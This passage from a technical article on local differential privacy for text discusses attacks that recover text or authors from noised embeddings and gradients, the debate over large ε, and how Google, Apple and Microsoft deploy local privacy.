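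Rewriting helped the static attacker on the emails, probably because fluent text looks more like the original text used for training. It hurt the adaptive attacker in every setting in the table, and also on Yelp under every other mechanism and budget tested with GPT-4o mini. The language model probably replaces some of the author's writing habits with patterns of its own. It also changes the length of the text, which word-by-word noise leaves unchanged.

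Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend using the same technique as a defence. The user sanitises the text at a fairly low ε, has a language model rewrite it, and releases only the rewritten version. Under the post-processing rule, the rewriting preserves the privacy guarantee, provided the model works only from the sanitised text. In the experiments, the three examples in the prompt came from the same dataset as the private texts, so a real user would need public examples.

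The forum posts provide little evidence about either attack or defence, because the adaptive attacker scored about 24% almost regardless of the protection, the same as if he had always named one author. All three datasets are public, so the language models may have seen them in training, which would make reconstruction look easier than it is for private text.

### Leakage through returned gradients

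In split learning, the server receives one vector per token. El Zein and Henderson give this as a reason transformer embeddings are especially revealing. Training also adds gradients to the traffic. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much these gradients help someone watching the traffic recover the text.

The attack was tested on 256 passages of 32 tokens, using GPT-2, a twelve-layer model, split after its sixth layer. The attacker had the public weights of the client's layers and 32 public passages, and used them to learn a simple map from vectors to tokens. This map gave a short list of candidate tokens for each position. The attacker then built the text from left to right, keeping the candidates whose recomputed vectors best matched the observed ones. An attacker who also saw the gradients used them to choose half of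 the candidates.

| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Vectors and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |

The gradients raise the share of tokens the attacker recovers correctly by only 3.2 percentage points, but they nearly triple the number of passages recovered exactly. An exact copy requires every token to be right, so small gains in token accuracy compound. If errors were independent, an attacker who gets 94.2% of tokens right would recover all 32 tokens in a passage 15% of the time, and one who gets 97.4% right would do so 43% of the time.

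The gain came from the content of the gradients. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker the gradients of a different passage, he recovered 93.9% of tokens, slightly fewer than with no gradients. When they added noise as large as a typical gradient value to the gradients he saw, he recovered 96.8%.

Noise on the outgoing vectors would not automatically protect these gradients, because they also depend on the true next tokens.

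The unit used to measure recovery also changes how good a defence looks. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, which blends each outgoing vector with a decoy, much as MixGuard does. Against this defence, the attacker rebuilt at most 1.5% of passages exactly but still recovered 83–91% of tokens, 48–66% of names and at least 94% of numbers. Secret mixup also raised the trained model's perplexity by 27–32%.

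A harsher defence did stop a simple attack. It rounded vectors and gradients to 4 bits, clipped the gradients, and added noise to them. A linear decoder then recovered little more of GPT-2's input than it would have by always guessing the most common token. Neither defence has a stated ε, and the researchers did not design new attacks against them, so a determined attacker might recover more.

### The dispute over large ε

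Defenders of a large ε point out that tested attacks often fail even when ε is too large for the proof to guarantee that they will. DP-Forward resisted several attacks at a stated central ε of 8, and borrowed voices resisted speaker recognition at ε = 100. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for models trained under central privacy. At ε = 7.5, the proof allows an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time about whether someone's record was in the training data, but this bound assumes the attacker already knows every other record.

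A more realistic attacker might know only that the training data are a random half of some larger group. Lowy and colleagues show that, for one common mechanism and some kinds of data, ε = 7.5 limits this attacker to 52.5% accuracy in guessing whether a particular record was used, compared with 50% by chance. Not knowing which other records were used makes that record harder to detect.

This explanation fails for local privacy because a noisy embedding contains only one person's data. Lowy and colleagues prove that with a single record, their realistic definition gives the same ε as ordinary differential privacy. A company therefore can't cite failed attacks on centrally trained models as evidence that a large local ε is safe.

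A better argument for a large local ε is that an attacker has many possible texts to choose from. Suppose a whole text has a correct guarantee of ε = 10, and the attacker considers a million texts equally likely. Alvim and colleagues proved a limit that gives him at most a 2.2% chance of picking the right one. If he already knows enough to narrow the list to a thousand, the limit rises to 96%. The same ε can therefore prevent him from recovering an unfamiliar text but do little to protect a detail he already partly knows.

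Critics object that a large ε appears to guarantee privacy but guarantees little. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes differential privacy's developers, who wrote that sound reasoning about its meaning "becomes unsound when ε is large" and warned of "privacy theatre". It also acknowledges that the US Census Bureau found protection against an attack at a larger ε. *Stolen Memories* (2019), which tests a membership attack on models trained with differential privacy, concludes that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

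The experiments on text support the critics' claim that attacks improve. With the same noise, a denoiser raised BLEU from 0.19 to 0.49, and training on sanitised reviews raised author identification from 20% to 74%. But these experiments do not show that ε = 10 for a whole text is unsafe. The noise Wang and colleagues overcame was equivalent to an ε in the thousands, and the Laplace mechanism's smallest total ε in the authorship tests was 77 per email, before multiplying by distance.

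How much users can rely on a large ε depends on whether it applies to a whole text or to each word, and on the noise used. With correctly calibrated Gaussian noise at ε = 10 for a whole text, an attacker who starts with even odds on a yes-or-no fact can guess it correctly from one vector at most 84% of the time. At ε = 10 per word, users have little assurance beyond the failure of the attacks tried so far. The server can also store the vectors and try better attacks later, when the phone can no longer add noise to them.

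## What deployed systems do

Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy on many millions of devices, mostly to count things, such as how many people use a certain emoji. None of the systems in the table trains a model on users' embeddings. The figures come from *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, and *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017).

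| System | What the device reports | ε per report | Reporting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's RAPPOR, in Chrome | The browser's homepage | 0.53 | Daily |
| Apple, emoji | An emoji the user typed | 4 | One a day |
| Apple, QuickType keyboard | A word missing from the phone's dictionary | 4 | Two a day |
| Apple, Health | Which type of health data the user edited | 2 | One a day |
| Apple, Safari | A website that drains the battery | 4 | Two a day |
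| Microsoft, Windows 10 | Seconds spent in each app | 1.672 for all apps together | Every six hours |

### Homepages in Chrome

Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage, and Google wanted to find out which sites were gaining from this. RAPPOR collected reports from about 14 million Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The browser prepared them as follows:

1. It hashed the homepage's domain to two positions in a string of 128 bits, and set those two bits to 1 and the rest to 0.
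2. It replaced each bit with a random one with probability 0.75, then stored the result permanently.
3. For each report, it sent a fresh random string, with a 75% chance of a 1 where the stored bit was 1 and a 50% chance where it was 0.

Step 2 limits what the server can learn by averaging many reports to the stored string, which has its own privacy guarantee. Without this step, averaging could reveal the homepage. Two homepages differ in at most four bits, so by the formula of Erlingsson and colleagues, ε for any number of reports on one homepage is at most 4·ln(0.625/0.375), or 2.04. Step 3 makes it harder to use the stored string to track a user. The protection weakens if the homepage keeps changing or the same person reports from several devices.

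With RAPPOR, Google could identify a domain only if more than about 14,000 browsers reported it. Google also needed a list of candidate domains to compare with the hashed reports. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidates passed the statistical test, but those few accounted for about 85% of homepages. Adding users helps only slowly, because N reports can reveal at most about √N/10 different strings, or 10,000 strings from ten billion reports. Google has since retired RAPPOR, according to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by the privacy blogger Ted.

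### Emoji and new words on Apple devices

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how a phone reports an emoji. The phone hashes the emoji to one of 1,024 positions in a bit string, sets that bit to 1 and the others to 0, and flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 4 this is about 12%, so a typical report contains around 120 false 1s. The formula uses ε/2 because the strings for two emoji can differ in two positions, and each adds up to ε/2 to the privacy loss. Apple's *Overview* gives the probability as 1/(1 + e^ε), which would allow a privacy loss of 8 at a stated ε of 4.

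New words are harder to count because the server has no list to check against. So the phone also sends a randomised fragment of the word, tagged with a short hash of the whole word. The server finds the most common fragments and joins those with matching tags. Apple discovered words such as "bruh", "tryna" and "Despacito" this way.

Apple's ε covers a single report, so 30 daily emoji reports at ε = 4 each add up to ε = 120. Apple says it removes IP addresses and all links between a user's records, which would stop it from combining them, but users have to trust Apple's server to do this.

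*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the code on Apple's computers and found a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2 per item, but a total limit of up to 16 across four uses, renewed every day. For QuickType, Ted lists a daily ε of 16, while an archived copy of Apple's *Overview* implies 8.

### App use in Windows

Microsoft's system sends one bit for each app. At ε = 1, the chance of sending a 1 rises linearly with use, from 27% for an unused app to 73% for one in use the whole time. The server can estimate average use from the share of 1s.

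The number of seconds changes from day to day, so storing one answer for each exact value, as RAPPOR does, would give little protection. The computer instead uses a secret random threshold to round the time to one of a few levels, and stores a random bit for each level. If someone's habits are steady, the computer keeps using the same stored bit. It also flips each bit with probability 0.2 before sending it, which makes it harder to tell when someone's habits change.

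Ding and colleagues report that the extra flips lower ε to 0.686 for one app. They report 1.672 for all apps combined, regardless of how many there are, because the apps share the same six hours. But their formula gives 0.57 and 1.34 for a flip probability of 0.2. The stated values would therefore overstate the privacy loss, unless the software flips bits less often than that.

The guarantee covers one six-hour round. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that reusing stored answers over longer periods violates differential privacy, because someone whose answers change is easy to tell from someone whose answers don't. They prove a weaker guarantee, which applies only among people who switch between the same number of levels at the same times. In data on 3 million users, more than 2 million shared the simplest pattern, in which the level never changed, but 1–5% had a pattern that at most one other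 person shared.

### Voting on synthetic messages

Emoji and homepages are short and often repeated, but almost every email is different, so counting exact matches would reveal nothing. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple described in 2025 how it learns what people write about without collecting their emails:

1. Apple uses a language model to write many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
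2. It computes an embedding of each and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in to analytics.
3. Each device takes a small sample of recent emails, computes their embeddings, and finds the closest synthetic one.
4. The device sends a noisy signal that indicates its choice.
5. Apple estimates which synthetic messages devices chose most often.
6. Apple uses the winners to generate training or test data, or varies them, for example by changing "tennis" to "soccer", and runs another round.

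The emails and their embeddings never leave the device. Apple first used the method for email features in beta software and said it would soon use it to improve email summaries.

Apple has not published this system's ε, the number of synthetic messages, or how often one device may vote. It says the same systems set the noise here and for Genmoji, its custom emoji, where hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. Such a threshold protects unusual messages in the totals, but one can't tell from it how much a single device's signal leaks.

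### Why a vote needs less noise

The knee-brace seller could use the same method to find out whether the strap breaks. It could write 500 synthetic reviews, including "The strap broke after a week", and have 100,000 phones each vote for the one closest to its owner's review. If each phone sends its vote as 500 bits and randomly flips bits as Apple's emoji system does at ε = 4, the count for each synthetic review has a typical error of about 135 phones, so a complaint shared by 1,000 customers would be easy to see.

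Suppose the phones instead send noisy embeddings of 768 numbers, and the server tries to count the same complaint. To make this as easy as possible, assume every customer's embedding exactly matches a synthetic one and the synthetic embeddings are all at right angles to each other. The server estimates the count for each synthetic embedding by adding up how far the noisy vectors point in its direction.

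| What each phone sends at ε = 4 | Typical error in the count | Phones needed to match the vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A vote with randomly flipped bits | 135 | 100,000 |
| An embedding of length 1 with Gaussian noise (δ = 0.00001) | 683 | 2.6 million |
| An embedding with L1 norm 1, spread evenly, with Laplace noise | about 6,200 | about 210 million |

Real embeddings overlap, which would make counting from noisy vectors even harder. Voting avoids this because the phone compares exact embeddings and adds noise only to the result. Each vote is in effect a vector with all its weight on one coordinate, the arrangement that Laplace noise harms least. Two votes therefore differ in at most two positions, however many synthetic reviews there are, while two embeddings can differ in all 768.

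The vote needs less noise because it contains much less information. It shows only which of 500 messages was closest to the review, so the seller can't learn about complaints it didn't think to include. If none of the messages mentions the buckle, customers with broken buckles will vote for something else, perhaps the strap. A single noisy vote is also of little use to a customer who wants a prediction or a reply.

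Voting can also be slow. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* notes that one voting method sends every user thousands of candidate texts in each of tens of rounds, which can take hours. The paper's own system replaces these rounds with two short exchanges. Each phone works out which cell of a grid its embedding falls in. Two servers then find the crowded cells and release a noisy average embedding for each, and a model turns these averages into synthetic texts.

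Clients' feedback on synthetic text can be more useful than noisy model updates. *POPri* (2025) uses this feedback to train the language model that writes the synthetic texts. It closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10% for federated learning with differential privacy.

### No known deployment trains on noisy embeddings

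A December 2026 search of company documents, research papers and deployment lists found no production system that trains a language or speech model on locally noised embeddings. One may still exist, because companies don't have to disclose their methods. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that even companies that use differential privacy often disclose too little about their settings.

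The closest examples in Ted's list come from Google. Its Gboard keyboard trains next-word prediction models with federated learning rather than noisy embeddings, at a central ε between 0.69 and 10.61 depending on the language. Google also trained a text-selection model for Android without requiring users to fully trust the server, at an ε "in the hundreds". Gboard also uses local noise to discover new words, with ε = 10 for each word and up to 60 words per user in 60 days. Combining many users' reports lowers the central ε to 0.32, but the result is again a count.

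Apple's experience suggests one reason companies might avoid training on noisy embeddings. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that Apple first tried local noise alone to learn what people photograph at popular places. The noise hid everything except "the most prominent signal", although this task, too, only required counting. Apple then combined weaker local noise with secure aggregation, in groups of 150,000 devices, and estimated the frequency of 4.5 million combinations of place and subject.

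Secure aggregation and confidential hardware are the main alternatives in use. In Apple's photo system, each phone splits its noisy report into two shares that look random on their own, and two servers each add up one set. Users must trust that nobody holds both servers' keys, because if someone does, only the local noise protects them. According to Su and colleagues, Apple and Google's Exposure Notification system, which warned people of possible contact with Covid-19, used shuffling for its statistics, so its users had to trust the shuffler. Confidential hardware processes the exact data in a protected part of a server, and the server proves to the phone which software it is running. Apple takes a related approach in Private Cloud Compute, which runs the AI models too large for its devices, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). Apple promises that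 nobody else can access the user's data. This approach does not reduce accuracy, and it can handle a request to draft a complaint about a knee brace, but users have to trust the chips, the software and the people who inspect them. If any of these fails, an attacker may see the whole text without any noise added.
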